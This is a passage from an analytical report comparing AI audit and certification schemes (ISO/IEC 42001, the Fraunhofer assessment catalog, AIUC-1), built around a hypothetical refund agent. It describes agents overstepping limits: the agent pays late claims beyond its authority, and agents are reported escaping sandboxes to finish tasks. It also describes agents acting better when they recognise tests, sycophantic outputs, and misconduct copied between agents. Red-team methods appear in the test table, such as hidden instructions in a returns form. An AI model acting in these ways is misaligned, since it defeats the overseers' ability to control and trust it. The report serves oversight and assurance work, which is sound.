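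| Agent boundaries | Inspect logs for unauthorized actions, unapproved tool use and drift in behavior | No, but the evidence comes from real use |
| Output validation | Confirm that red teams regularly attack the system, including by trying to provoke harmful autonomous actions | No. Someone else has run it |
| Sandboxing | Review evidence of tests of the sandbox's limits, such as attempts to gain extra privileges | No. The auditor reads reports of the attempts |

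The second row matters most for an agent that might exceed its authority. A settings file can show a $100 limit on refunds while a second, forgotten connection to the payments system has no limit at all. Trying to refund $150 through each connection would reveal the missing limit, which the file doesn't show. Similarly, someone who reviewed only the settings of the sandboxes that OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 could easily have found nothing wrong.

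The instruction to inspect logs is probably the best of the five for catching behavior that appears only in deployment. Logs show what the agent did with real customers, and an agent that behaves well when it detects a test has no particular reason to do so in ordinary work. The same steps require the auditor to confirm that violations lead to an investigation. The auditor decides how many entries to inspect and over what period.

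Elsewhere the wording is loose. In one step on output validation, the auditor is to "monitor" how well the control works, which sounds like a continuing job for the company's own staff. Under input validation, the auditor verifies the company's filters "against AI-specific threats". The natural way to do that is to send the filters hostile inputs, but an auditor short of time could argue that last quarter's test report is enough. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to apply professional judgment, which allows them to test the live system but probably doesn't require it.

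### An audit of an agent that has begun to overpay

Suppose the retailer has now followed the proper process. In August it approved the refund tool, with two signatures, on the condition that the agent pay only claims made within the returns window and send the rest to a clerk. It also updated its impact assessment and ran new tests, in which the agent refused every late claim. In September the agent reads a case log where someone marked a mistaken late refund as resolved, and it starts to pay similar claims. By October, one refund in a hundred is outside the agent's authority. An ISO auditor then arrives for the stage 2 audit.

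The documents are in order and their dates match. The weekly monitoring report shows quicker settlements and happier customers, much like the good results from OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o. The support manager believes the agent is working well and says so in her interview.

The bad refunds are in the event log. If the auditor draws 25 refunds at random and compares each with its purchase date, the chance of finding at least one bad refund is 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22%. With 100 refunds it rises to about 63%. But the control on event logs concerns whether the company keeps them, so an auditor checking only that could look at a late refund, see that the entry is complete, and not question the refund itself. Reading the agent's replies to customers may not help either, since Mohammadi's grader could not find skipped checks that way.

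The auditor's findings therefore depend heavily on what the retailer has already found. Perhaps someone in finance noticed the late refunds in September and reported them, and the engineers restricted the tool, corrected the case log and added similar late claims to their tests. The auditor would then see a record of an agent that exceeded its authority, but the record would count in the retailer's favor because the company caught the problem and dealt with the cause.

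If nobody noticed the late refunds, the result of the audit depends largely on whether the auditor asks how the retailer knows that the agent is keeping to the returns window. The standard requires a company to monitor whether its controls are effective, and customer satisfaction doesn't measure that. A good auditor would ask, get a vague answer and record a nonconformity. The retailer would then add a weekly comparison of refunds with purchase dates, which would expose the late ones. A less curious auditor would accept the satisfaction figures, and the retailer would receive its certificate while the agent was still refunding shoes outside the returns window.

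### The case for auditing the organization

Testers can look only for failures that someone has thought of, as Anthropic found with its security exercises. ISO/IEC's *Information technology*, the catalog entry for the 42001 standard, lists monitoring, internal audit, management review and corrective action among the requirements for a management system, and none of these depends on predicting why an AI system will fail. The weekly comparison with purchase dates, for example, will catch late refunds whether they come from a reworded prompt, the agent's memory or another company's agent.

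This is a good argument, and OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports it. The company responded to the failures it saw in internal use by following roughly the cycle that ISO/IEC 42001 prescribes. The break-in at Hugging Face supports the argument with an example of failure, because an early warning inside OpenAI did not help the leaders who later had to respond. An auditor might have found this weakness by picking a few staff warnings and tracing who had acted on each one.

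The argument assumes that the management system works, but an auditor has only a few weeks and a sample of records to judge whether it does. ISO/IEC 42001 notes that controls may not always have the intended effect. Corrective action also comes after the failure. The retailer can absorb a few hundred wrongful refunds while it learns, but real systems had already installed Mythos 5's malicious package by the time anyone could correct the model. When an agent can do serious harm quickly, the company needs good evidence about the agent itself before deploying it. ISO/IEC 42001 largely leaves the company to decide how much evidence is enough.

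## Assessing one application: the Fraunhofer catalog and similar catalogs

How much evidence an AI system needs before release depends on what it does and whom it can harm. Assessment catalogs help developers and assessors decide how much one application needs in its actual setting. One of the most detailed is by Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, and was published in German in 2021 and in English in 2023. An assessor who works through its roughly 160 pages reaches a reasoned judgment on whether the application is trustworthy, which a certifier could use as evidence.

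### From a description to a judgment

The developer first writes a short profile of the application, covering its inputs and outputs, who supervises it, whether it keeps learning in use, and where it should not be used. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) defines an AI application as an input-output mapping in a given context. It consists of a model and its "embedding", the ordinary software that feeds the model data, checks its results and acts on them. For pedestrian detection in a self-driving car, for example, the application includes the software that checks the detections for consistency but not the software that plans the route.

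The developer then analyzes how much protection the application needs in six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each one, the developer rates the damage a failure could do as low, medium or high, and gives reasons. If the rating is low, the developer normally does no further work on that dimension. Reliability cannot be rated low, because if wrong outputs did hardly any harm, a program that produced random outputs could replace the application.

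Each remaining dimension has its own risk areas, such as ordinary inputs, corrupted inputs and changes during operation for reliability. In each area the developer identifies the risks, sets objectives and turns them into criteria, with numbers where possible. The catalog lists metrics but sets no pass marks, since a pass mark that suits one use would be too lax or too strict for another. Poretschkin and colleagues illustrate this with a German standards roadmap. It recommends that machine translations score at least 35 out of 100 for similarity to a human translation when used for social media posts, and at least 45 for medical letters.

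To show that the application meets its criteria, the developer lists measures that affect the data, the model, the embedding or the running system. Each measure is marked with the evidence it requires, which can be documentation, a test report, a process description or some combination. An assessor can rely on the developer's test results, or run new tests to give the assessment more weight.

At the end of the assessment, the remaining risks in each dimension count as negligible, acceptable or unacceptable. An application passes if all its risks are negligible and cannot pass if any is unacceptable. If some are acceptable and the rest negligible, it can pass only if the developer plausibly shows that the remaining risks are unavoidable because reducing them would make another dimension worse. For example, a bank might accept a slightly less accurate credit model because its experts can understand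 how that model reaches a decision.

An application can pass before anyone has used it. In that case, the assessor mainly considers whether the processes for dealing with later changes would be sufficient, and "not necessarily whether these processes are actually implemented". If the application is already running, the assessor should also check that the processes exist and work. Before launch, the retailer in the refund story could get credit for a plan to compare refunds with purchase dates every week, but six months later an assessor should want to see the comparisons.

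### Which criteria call for measurements

The main criterion on autonomy requires the developer to assign the application to one of four levels. Under human control, the AI only assists, and a person takes every further step. With a human in the loop, the AI cannot complete a task until a person confirms it. With a human on the loop, the AI normally works alone, as in automated lending, while a person supervises and can correct its decisions afterwards. With the human out of the loop, the AI acts alone even when something goes wrong, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. The developer must then explain "what the selected level of autonomy means in practice" and why that level is appropriate.

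All of this is written argument. No measure in the chapter on autonomy and control requires a test report, but the chapters on fairness, reliability and safety require many.

| Requirement | What the developer provides | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Level of autonomy | One of the four levels, with reasons and rules for human control | Written argument |
| Human supervision | An account of who watches the system, how, and with what tools | Documentation and a process description |
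| Shutdown | Scenarios for switching the system off, and the technical means | Documentation |
| Reliability during operation | Intervals for checking the system again, and thresholds for a new evaluation | Written argument for the numbers, then measurements against them |
| Fairness during operation | Regular checks of outputs against the chosen definition of fairness | Documentation, a process description and a test report |
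| Safety before launch | A trial of the installed system with every relevant trigger of a malfunction | Documentation and a test report |

Poretschkin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change during operation. In concept drift, the world changes around the system, as when people began to wear masks in front of face recognition systems trained before the pandemic. In model drift, the model keeps learning and gets worse. The developer must choose how often to check for both and define "in which scenarios re-evaluation of the AI application is required". How often to check depends on how fast change is likely. For a system that recognizes road users, the developer might check once a year whether it detects new kinds, such as e-scooter riders. The retailer would struggle to justify a yearly check for its refund agent, which went wrong within weeks.

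This method's great strength is that it ties each criterion to an actual use. The company picks its own tests and pass marks, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001, but here it has to justify each choice by what the application does and what harm a mistake would do. That would have helped with the overpaying agent, whose weekly report showed quicker settlements and happier customers. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that developers always lose something when they turn a requirement such as customer satisfaction into a number, and they recommend using as many different metrics as possible. An assessor following this advice would have asked for a measure of whether the refunds were correct.

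### A trial on a small, fixed system

According to the catalog's foreword, Fraunhofer's scientists had already used it in pilot assessments with companies. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) gives a more detailed account from outside Fraunhofer. It applies the catalog to RIOT, an art installation from 2018 in which a film changes with the viewer's emotions. A webcam photographs the viewer's face, and a small neural network from the open-source project EmoPy classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise. The network has 15,640 adjustable parameters, and its code is public. RIOT is therefore very well suited to a catalog about inputs and outputs.

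The assessors could not establish which model had run in the installation because nobody had disclosed it, so they assumed it was EmoPy's best-performing network, unaltered. The original team had moved on, and although the lead developer answered questions, some details were no longer available. The assessors filled gaps with assumptions and treated articles and videos about the project as its documentation.

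They rated four dimensions as medium and two, transparency and safety, as low. They examined only reliability and fairness in detail, leaving out autonomy and control even though they had rated it medium. On reliability, they concluded that the system performed well enough within its scope but lacked complete documentation and tests of its robustness. On fairness, they found no defined metrics and no list of groups that the system might treat worse. They could not reach a positive result in either dimension.

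This finding concerns missing records and doesn't show whether the network misreads some people's faces more often than others'. The assessors judged the network's accuracy by combining results that the developers had published. Because the code was available, they could also have run the network on faces of different ages and skin colors and compared the error rates, which the catalog allows. They would have learned more about fairness that way than by searching old articles.

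Autischer and colleagues criticize the catalog for dealing only with documentation and never directly with code, which makes it nearly impossible to use on a project that consists of code alone. They also found it slow to use, with some nearly duplicate questions and little guidance on how to answer them. Assessors do usually read documents, but some of the required documents are test reports, which a developer can't write honestly without running the system. The study is also limited because it is work in progress on one abandoned system, with no developers who could run a missing test and send in the result. Autischer and colleagues still consider the catalog effective, and they praise its careful separation of the model from the software around it.

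### What other catalogs do differently

Autischer and colleagues compared the Fraunhofer catalog with two others, which they did not apply. One comes from TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, and Johannes Kepler University Linz. It concentrates on technical questions and computer security, and treats machine learning as something that experts can analyze in detail. The full catalog might give an assessor the technical guidance that the Fraunhofer catalog lacks, but only a summary is public. The catalog also starts with low-risk systems that learned from labeled examples, such as a classifier trained on sorted photographs, which are very different from an agent that handles refunds.

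The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote the other catalog, for auditing machine learning in public services. It comes with a spreadsheet and groups its questions by topic, such as data. Autischer and colleagues expect it to be faster to use but to require more expertise, because it has fewer explicit steps for the auditor to follow. The risks it lists include too much attention to numerical metrics at the expense of compliance, and misunderstandings between a system's owners and its developers. Both could plausibly affect a refund agent, for example if its owner wants complaints settled within the returns policy but its developers aim only to meet a target for settling them quickly.

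Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which shares the initials BSI with the British certifier, has a catalog called AIC4 for auditing AI services in the cloud. It covers a service's whole life cycle, including robustness, data quality and bias. But according to Poretschkin and colleagues, it does not specify the requirements for these risks or explain how to assess whether a particular system meets them. Fraunhofer has an interest in making this criticism, although it also works with the agency on a project to develop AI assessments. If the description is right, AIC4 gives an auditor a list of subjects to cover but does not say what standard a refund agent would have to meet, or how that would differ from the standard for a translation service.

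### The extension to foundation models

The original catalog assumes that a developer trains a model for one task. Most agents instead run on foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) extends Fraunhofer's method to applications built on these models.

They keep the six dimensions and still assess the application, because the same model can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. They compare this with ordinary programming. A team that lets a model write some of its code has no reason to drop its tests, since the tests justify confidence in the program whoever wrote it. Similarly, a good result for the underlying model does not replace testing the retailer's agent on the retailer's own cases.

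Testing does get harder, however. Carmakers can systematically describe the conditions in which a car has to work and search them for weak points. Mock and colleagues consider an equivalent description practically impossible for a foundation model. Developers instead use benchmarks, which compare models on types of task and were not designed for any one company's use. A developer also has to find good wording for the model's instructions by trial and error and check it on labeled examples. Because such applications are quick to build, Mock and colleagues don't expect all of them to undergo quality checks. The new refund tool, which the retailer connected when it was short of clerks, is an application of this kind.

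The paper also explains that a model uses tools by writing a request, which the software around it recognizes and carries out before adding the result to the model's input. Some tools only fetch information, while others take actions such as sending an email. Mock and colleagues note that applications built this way are often called autonomous agents. Their overview of risks lists "autonomous agents that develop unexpectedly" under autonomy and control, and access to outside systems under reliability. But their discussion of autonomy then turns to people who trust an AI blindly, become emotionally dependent on it or lose their own skills. An assessor would learn little from it about how to check an agent's use of a payment tool.

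Fraunhofer IAIS's web page on its *AI Assessment Catalog* gives voice assistants, the analysis of application documents and autonomous driving as examples of AI in use. The page lists no separate edition for agents.

### The autonomy criterion applied to a refund agent

Suppose the retailer uses the catalog in August, when it approves the refund tool. The agent may pay claims made within the returns window and must send late ones to a clerk. Before the retailer reaches the criterion on autonomy, it has to rate the dimension that the criterion belongs to. The rating depends on how far the system restricts what users and affected people can perceive or do, and financial loss counts only marginally. A customer who gets too much money has lost no freedom, so the retailer could argue for a low rating and skip the criterion. But the agent also decides who gets paid at once and who waits for a clerk,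 and under the catalog, systems that give people few ways to intervene need more protection. The retailer therefore settles on a medium rating.

The retailer then has to choose a level. For claims within the window, a human is on the loop, because the agent pays and a clerk can review the payment later. For late claims, a human is in the loop, because nothing happens until a clerk agrees. The criterion provides one level for the whole application, but the agent's level depends on the claim, so the retailer chooses "on the loop" and explains the exception for late claims in the text.

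The catalog is still useful here. It classifies a fraud detector as "on the loop" only if people can override its decisions afterwards. A good assessor would apply the same reasoning to refunds and ask whether the retailer can get money back from a customer who has already spent it. If it can't, the agent is effectively "out of the loop" whenever it pays, and the retailer needs a stronger argument or a delay before each payment. An assessor who looked only at the company's procedures might miss this problem.

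In the supporting documents, the retailer names the clerk who reviews refunds, explains how the support manager can disconnect the tool, and tells customers how to complain. One measure requires a plan of roles and permissions, but the plan covers which people may do what, such as override the agent's decisions, and not which tools the agent may use. The file is complete, and the assessor accepts it.

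In September the agent reads the mistaken refund in the case log and begins to pay late claims itself. For those claims it has moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop" without anyone's approval. The autonomy criterion gives the assessor no way to detect this, because the level is a design decision that the developer justifies in writing. The criterion does not specify how often the agent must keep to its level or require a test of whether it does.

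The catalog's most demanding tests, which expose the installed system to everything that might make it fail, belong to the safety and security dimension. A system that can cause at most moderate financial damage gets a low rating there, so if the retailer's agent handles only modest sums, the retailer can usually skip that chapter and its tests. The chapter on autonomy still applies, but it requires no such tests.

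Reliability remains, and it does require tests. The retailer could measure the share of refunds that comply with its policy and set a target of 99.9%. It would also have to show that its test cases cover the inputs it expects. The simplest method in the catalog is to divide the possible inputs into a grid and check that every cell contains some data. With six ranges for the age of the purchase, five for the price and eight reasons for the return, the grid has 240 cells. A few thousand old claims might fill it.

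That would be a decent test of a program that only sorts claims into "pay" and "send to a clerk". The agent also reads the case log, the carrier's messages and the results of its own earlier steps, and the grid covers none of these. The retailer could separate logs with a mistaken refund from those without one, bringing the grid to 480 cells, but only if someone thought of doing so. Where the inputs are too open-ended to count, Poretschkin and colleagues accept a qualitative argument, along with a strategy such as logging new situations as they arise. This is sensible, but it helps only after a new situation has occurred.

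The catalog treats an application as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which causes a similar difficulty with results. Its listed metrics, such as accuracy, mostly compare an output with a correct answer, so an agent that never looks at the purchase date can still score well if the test claims are valid. The retailer may propose its own metric, such as the share of payments that follow an eligibility check, but the catalog doesn't help it choose one. On the same view, evaluation awareness is a coverage problem, because the test orders lack something that real orders have. The retailer could fix that by using real orders, but only if it knew how the agent recognized the test.

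The catalog excludes interaction between agents by design. Poretschkin and colleagues state that an assessor can examine several AI components separately, but that the catalog does not address how they interact. The retailer's agent and the carrier's agent could each pass, yet their interaction could still lead to a refund for a parcel that was flagged as possibly lost but had arrived.

The catalog can be applied fairly well to changes during operation. Its safety chapter gives an example of concept drift in which someone replaces a machine's motors with ones that have different tolerances, so the old safety limits no longer suit the machine. An assessor could reasonably treat the retailer's refund tool the same way, since first connecting it changed the software around the model. The reliability chapter also has a procedure for models that keep learning, in which the developer saves every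 new version and tests it on both old and new data. The retailer could do this with the agent's case log by saving a copy each week and repeating the August tests with that copy in place. In September, those tests would have run with the mistaken refund in the log, and the agent would probably have paid some of the late claims that it had sent to a clerk a month earlier.

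## Certifying the agent: AIUC-1

AIUC-1 requires an outside tester to try to make the refund agent exceed its authority, which the Fraunhofer catalog does not require. The scheme belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that raised $15 million to build insurance, auditing and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). Its customers include companies that sell agents and companies that build them for their own use. BlackLine, which sells software for financial operations, announced a certificate in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). According to CFO Dive, the accounting firm KPMG has one for a single agent, which interviews KPMG staff by voice and summarizes what they know.

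AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, filed in July 2026 with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, reproduces the requirements and controls in the July 15 release of AIUC-1. That release has 51 requirements in force, on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. For each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a company should have and, for most, optional ones.

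### Who examines what

The retailer in the refund story would begin by choosing which agent to certify. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the later steps, which take most companies four to eight weeks. AIUC compares the company's policies, safeguards and test procedures with the standard, then helps the company close the gaps. Next, AIUC attacks the agent and records how it responds. An accredited auditor then examines the evidence. Finally, AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate itself.

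The auditor's work is much like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* says that BSI audits governance, policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC carries out the attacks on the agent, so BSI's name beside an AIUC-1 certificate does not mean that BSI tested the agent in this way.

The attacks are the main reason to want this certificate in addition to the others. Sensiba (2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001 does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work, or how badly the agent fails when they don't. Sensiba is an accounting firm that became a fully accredited AIUC-1 assessor in November, so it has an interest in promoting the scheme, but its comparison is fair.

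### The six outside tests

Six of the 51 requirements call for third-party testing at least every three months. The right-hand column shows what a tester might try on the retailer's agent.

| Requirement | What the tester attacks or measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| B001 | Resistance to hostile inputs, such as arguments meant to talk the model out of its rules or instructions hidden in material it reads | A returns form contains the hidden line "approve this claim" |
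| C010 | Harmful outputs: distressed or angry replies, high-risk advice, offensive content, bias and deception | An abusive customer tries to provoke an insult |
| C011 | Outputs outside the agent's purpose | A customer asks for medical advice |
| C012 | Further high-risk outputs from the company's own list of risks | Whatever the retailer has listed |
| D002 | Hallucinations, meaning invented facts | A customer asks about a warranty that doesn't exist |
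| D004 | Tool calls that take unauthorized actions, reach restricted information or exceed the agent's scope | A customer demands a refund for five-month-old shoes |

Not every agent has to undergo all six tests. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, which reproduces an earlier version of the standard, lists tool-call testing as mandatory for agents that automate tasks. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* lists hallucination testing as mandatory for agents that generate text or speech. In both cases, the evidence is a report on the test.

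For five of the six requirements, the company also keeps records of the assessor's qualifications and independence, and of each test's scope, results and repairs. The exception is the requirement on hostile inputs. Its title specifies third-party testing, but its text describes an "adversarial testing program" without mentioning a third party. The difference is probably small in practice, since AIUC counts this test among its external evaluations.

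A company has much less freedom under AIUC-1 than under ISO/IEC 42001, since it can't choose not to test for hallucinations or unauthorized tool calls if the relevant requirement applies to its agent. But it still has a lot of influence over how assessors run the tests. Under requirement C001, the company lists its AI risks and grades their severity according to its own risk tolerance. Assessors then base the scope and methods of most tests on that list. For harmful outputs, they also use public benchmarks such as ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about minority groups.

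The July text requires results and repairs but sets no pass mark for any of the six tests, so someone still has to decide how many failures are too many. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC tests agents on more than 5,000 adversarial scenarios, but the retailer would need to know how many of them involve refunds and how often its agent may fail.

The fixed categories also have gaps. They include angry replies but not excessive agreement, so OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update might have passed the test for harmful outputs. A tester might still have caught the update if she had classed its encouragement of impulsive actions as high-risk advice.

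The requirements on cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction provide even weaker evidence about the agent. Their core evidence is the model developer's own test results, so the retailer could meet them with documents from the company that supplies its model. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to check the testing behind the safety and society domains because documentation alone can satisfy a requirement in some categories. These two requirements also concern people who misuse an agent, rather than an agent that breaks into another company's systems on its own initiative, as OpenAI's did in July.

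### The refund example, from risk to decision

AIUC gives the FSB a hypothetical case very similar to the retailer's, in which an agent tries to pay an unauthorized refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The control objective is that the agent can use only approved tools, within the authority and limits set for its task.

Suppose the retailer lets its agent refund up to $100 for claims made within the returns window. To show that it has the necessary safeguards, the retailer would produce the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools and check each request before it goes through, the caps on the number and size of refunds, and a log of every tool call. It could also require a clerk to approve sensitive payments, which AIUC treats as a supplement.

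A $90 refund on a five-month-old order uses an approved tool and stays under the cap, so it passes both checks. To stop it, the software has to compare the purchase date with the returns window before paying. The payment would then fail regardless of whether the agent had read a bad example in the case log, believed a dishonest customer or recognized that nobody was testing it.

This is probably AIUC-1's best protection against behavior that nobody predicted, but it only works for rules that software can check. Software can check whether a return is within the allowed dates. Deciding whether shoes fell apart because of a defect or because the owner hiked in them takes judgment, which is part of the reason the retailer uses an agent.

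The tester then tries to get past the safeguards. She might say that a manager has approved an exception, ask about another customer's order, or press the agent to promise compensation it has no authority to offer. Suppose three of her 60 late claims succeed because the software mistakes the exchange date for the purchase date. The test report records this, the retailer corrects the date check, and the tester repeats the claims. The report also gives the criteria for passing, the remaining risk, any conditions on approval, and the level of wrongful refunds that should trigger an alarm once the agent is in use.

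Finally, the company that uses the agent decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. AIUC states that neither the assessor nor the tool's supplier makes this decision. The method provides clearly better evidence than a settings file or a written argument about autonomy, because someone has tried to obtain a wrongful refund and recorded whether the money went out.

### How the tests fare against the four sources

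AIUC-1 handles differences in configuration best. Sigman says AIUC evaluates the agent's performance in production, which should mean with the tools and permissions it has when it serves real customers. If AIUC had tested the retailer's agent after the refund tool went live, a tester who asked for a late refund would probably have received one. Later changes are left to the retests and the company's own approval procedure.

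Testing in production could also reveal some problems that develop over time. By the October audit, the agent had learned from the case log to mishandle late claims, and an auditor who sampled refunds at random could easily have missed the problem. A tester who filed a dozen late claims would be much more likely to catch it. But the test works only if the agent can read the live case log. None of the six requirements mentions an agent's memory, and a tester who used a clean copy of the agent could get the same good result as in August.

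Interaction is harder. Most of the attacks in the July text are attempts to mislead the agent, for example by a customer or through a hidden instruction. But OpenAI's long-running model escaped its sandbox to finish its task, without anyone misleading it. The requirement on tool calls is broad enough to cover such cases, because it includes decisions beyond the agent's intended scope. To test for them, though, the tester would have to set up a situation in which breaking a rule helps the agent succeed, which AIUC-1 doesn't require.

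The table compares the six tests with four kinds of behavior from the incidents and experiments. The retailer could add the entries in the last column to its own list of risks, which would bring them under requirement C012.

| Behavior | Closest test among the six | What the retailer could add |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in long tasks | None specifies how long a task should last | The agent abandons the returns policy late in a session of 200 claims |
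| Cheating to reach a goal | Partly covered by the tests for deception and unauthorized tool calls | The agent marks complaints as settled without settling them |
| Misconduct that spreads between agents | None | The agent copies a wrongful refund from another agent's work |
| Recognition of tests | None | The agent is stricter with test orders than with matching real ones |

Other parts of AIUC-1 address communication between agents through encryption, proof of identity and, as an option, limits on the permissions one agent can inherit from another. These help against impostors, but in Vaid's experiments the bad example came from a genuine teammate with permission to post it.

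AIUC evidently knows about this gap in testing. It recommends to the FSB that tests before and after deployment cover interactions between agents and recovery from failures. It also recommends monitoring an agent's sequence of actions as well as its final outputs. The testing recommendation goes further than AIUC's own six testing requirements, which don't mention interactions between agents or recovery from failures.

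C012 might fill the gaps, because AIUC would have to test for copied refunds if the retailer listed them as a high risk. Its wording is a small obstacle. It refers to "high-risk outputs", and an agent that skips an eligibility check may still produce a flawless reply. But the accompanying control refers more broadly to "high-risk areas", and a sensible assessor would accept a wrongful payment as an output.

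The larger problem is that the company writes the list itself. Each entry adds a test the agent might fail, so a company that mainly wants a certificate has a reason to keep the list short. An auditor has some grounds to object, because under C001 the list should change with emerging threats and incidents. By late 2026, an auditor could reasonably ask why a company that runs many agents together had no entry for misconduct that spreads from one agent to another. But the company could answer that its agents only handle shoes, and the July text contains no specific requirement the auditor could cite in reply.

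Test recognition would remain a problem even if the retailer listed it. A tester in production has some advantage, since the tools and the surrounding software are real. But her test customers and orders may still look artificial, and she needs comparable real cases to find out whether the agent treats them differently.

AIUC's advice on evidence could make evaluation awareness harder to detect. AIUC urges the FSB not to rely on a model's written reasoning, which may not match the steps the model took, and to prefer records of tool calls, permissions and results. That is good advice for deciding whether a refund was authorized. But Anthropic learned from Mythos 5's reasoning that the model kept calling its environment simulated, and its actions would have been much harder to interpret without that reasoning. AIUC accepts summaries of reasoning as a supplement, and AIUC-1 lists reasoning logs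 as an option. A tester looking for evaluation awareness should ask for them, though a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

### What a vendor's certificate leaves to the buyer

AIUC tells the FSB that assessing only the underlying model "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled". It takes the same view of AI providers' certificates. A bank can use them when choosing a supplier, but they do not show that the bank has set up its own system properly. The bank still has to examine that system's data connections, tools, permissions, human oversight and limits.

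AIUC's position that a provider's certificate is insufficient is candid for a company that sells certificates, and it applies to AIUC-1 as well. Suppose the retailer buys a certified agent from a software vendor and connects it to its own payments system. For the retailer, the AIUC-1 certificate is a provider's certificate. It may be accurate about the agent that AIUC tested, but AIUC has never seen the retailer's spending limits, returns policy or case log.

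How much this matters depends on who uses the agent. KPMG built its interviewing agent and uses it internally, so the tested setup can be close to the one in daily use. BlackLine sells to other companies, which presumably connect the software to their own accounts and give it different permissions, so one certificate can be less informative about each company's setup. Even for KPMG's internal agent, the certification is "evidence of rigor" but does not eliminate the risks, Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG told CFO Dive.

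AIUC also separates certification from what it calls deployment-specific assurance, a judgment about whether the controls suit a particular use and, where relevant, work there. It says that neither guarantees safety, so a buyer can't fairly accuse it of hiding its product's limits. But a buyer may see only the badge on the vendor's website and never read the filing to financial regulators that discloses those limits.

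### The disputes over scope and incentives

Zeltser objects that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as an agent, which one to certify, and which tools and data to include. The July requirements and controls contain no definition, although AIUC proposes one for the FSB's glossary, along with a separate definition of the larger system in which an agent works. Sigman says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, but the July requirements don't oblige them to. The retailer could certify an agent that answers questions about opening hours and leave out the one that pays refunds.

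The vendor also chooses its auditor. Zeltser points to SOC 2, where firms compete for repeat business and promises of a "fast and easy" audit have threatened the credibility of the reports. An AIUC-1 auditor has the same incentive to be lenient. AIUC's technical tests reduce this problem somewhat, because even an auditor who accepts a weak policy document can't make the agent withstand a test attack.

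A more serious objection concerns AIUC's own position, since it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents. Zeltser cites Zack Korman, who argues that this combination creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, which charge the companies they rate and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

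KPMG's announcement of its certificate lists the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, as AIUC's partners in developing the standard. It also describes a consortium of more than 250 security leaders from large companies. An earlier announcement by Schellman, the first accredited auditor, gave the number as more than 60. Many of these people buy software and would suffer from a lax standard, so they are a useful check on what AIUC writes, but they don't check how it grades a particular agent.

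AIUC has another conflict of interest because it helps the company close its gaps, then tests the result and decides on the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 bans certifiers from advising clients, but that ban doesn't apply to AIUC-1. The help may well make agents safer, but if AIUC recommended the retailer's date check, it has a reason to overlook flaws in that check. AIUC is also the assessor under the current model, so companies following AIUC-1 keep records of AIUC's own independence.

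AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would directly cost AIUC money. The argument has some force, and AIUC does differ in this respect from the rating agencies, which did not insure the bonds they rated. The argument's strength depends on how large the losses are and how much of them AIUC bears.

As a hypothetical example, suppose AIUC would earn $60,000 by certifying a doubtful agent, and that the agent is two percentage points more likely than a sound one to cause a $1 million claim. The extra expected loss is 0.02 × $1 million, or $20,000, so certifying the agent is profitable. If the claim would be $10 million, the extra expected loss is $200,000, and AIUC would be better off refusing. But if only one in four certified companies buys AIUC's insurance, the average extra loss falls to $50,000, and certifying is profitable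 again. The loss falls further if AIUC passes part of the risk to other insurers.

The incentive is therefore strongest for large losses that lead to claims. It does little about a stream of wrongful $90 refunds, which the retailer would probably absorb, or about harm to people who never make a claim. Because an insurer can also charge more to cover a risky agent, AIUC has good reason to find out how risky an agent is, but less reason to publish what it finds or refuse the certificate.

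A failure common to many agents would be the hardest case. Certified agents from different companies may run on the same model, so one bad update to that model could produce claims from all of them in the same week, and AIUC can't lose more money than it has. AIUC warns the FSB that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can cause "correlated false confidence". It discloses its commercial interest in the same filing and recommends that financial institutions be free to use other methods. These disclosures help, but they don't change who controls the tests.

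### The joint offering with the accountants

On October 19, 2026, the AICPA, which publishes the criteria for SOC 2 reports, announced an assurance certification with AIUC. Bramwell reports that the two organizations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's own magazine, also calls it the first of its kind. According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), the certification combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1.

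SOC 2 and AIUC-1 complement each other fairly well. SOC 2 covers the company's controls, and AIUC-1 adds tests that attack the agent. In the original refund story, an accountant might find that nobody approved the new tool, while a tester might find that it refunds old shoes. Even together, the two schemes don't specifically require a test of whether the agent copies bad decisions from other agents.

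The AICPA's involvement also gives AIUC-1 some outside authority. Zeltser had observed that AIUC-1's claim to be a standard rested on AIUC's own authority, while the AICPA stood behind SOC 2. Its involvement does less to fix AIUC's conflict of interest. If AIUC still runs the technical tests, decides whether to grant the AIUC-1 certificate and sells the insurance, the customer gets an accountant's opinion on the company's controls but no assessment of the agent from anyone other than AIUC.

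## Outside assessment in law and in government agreements

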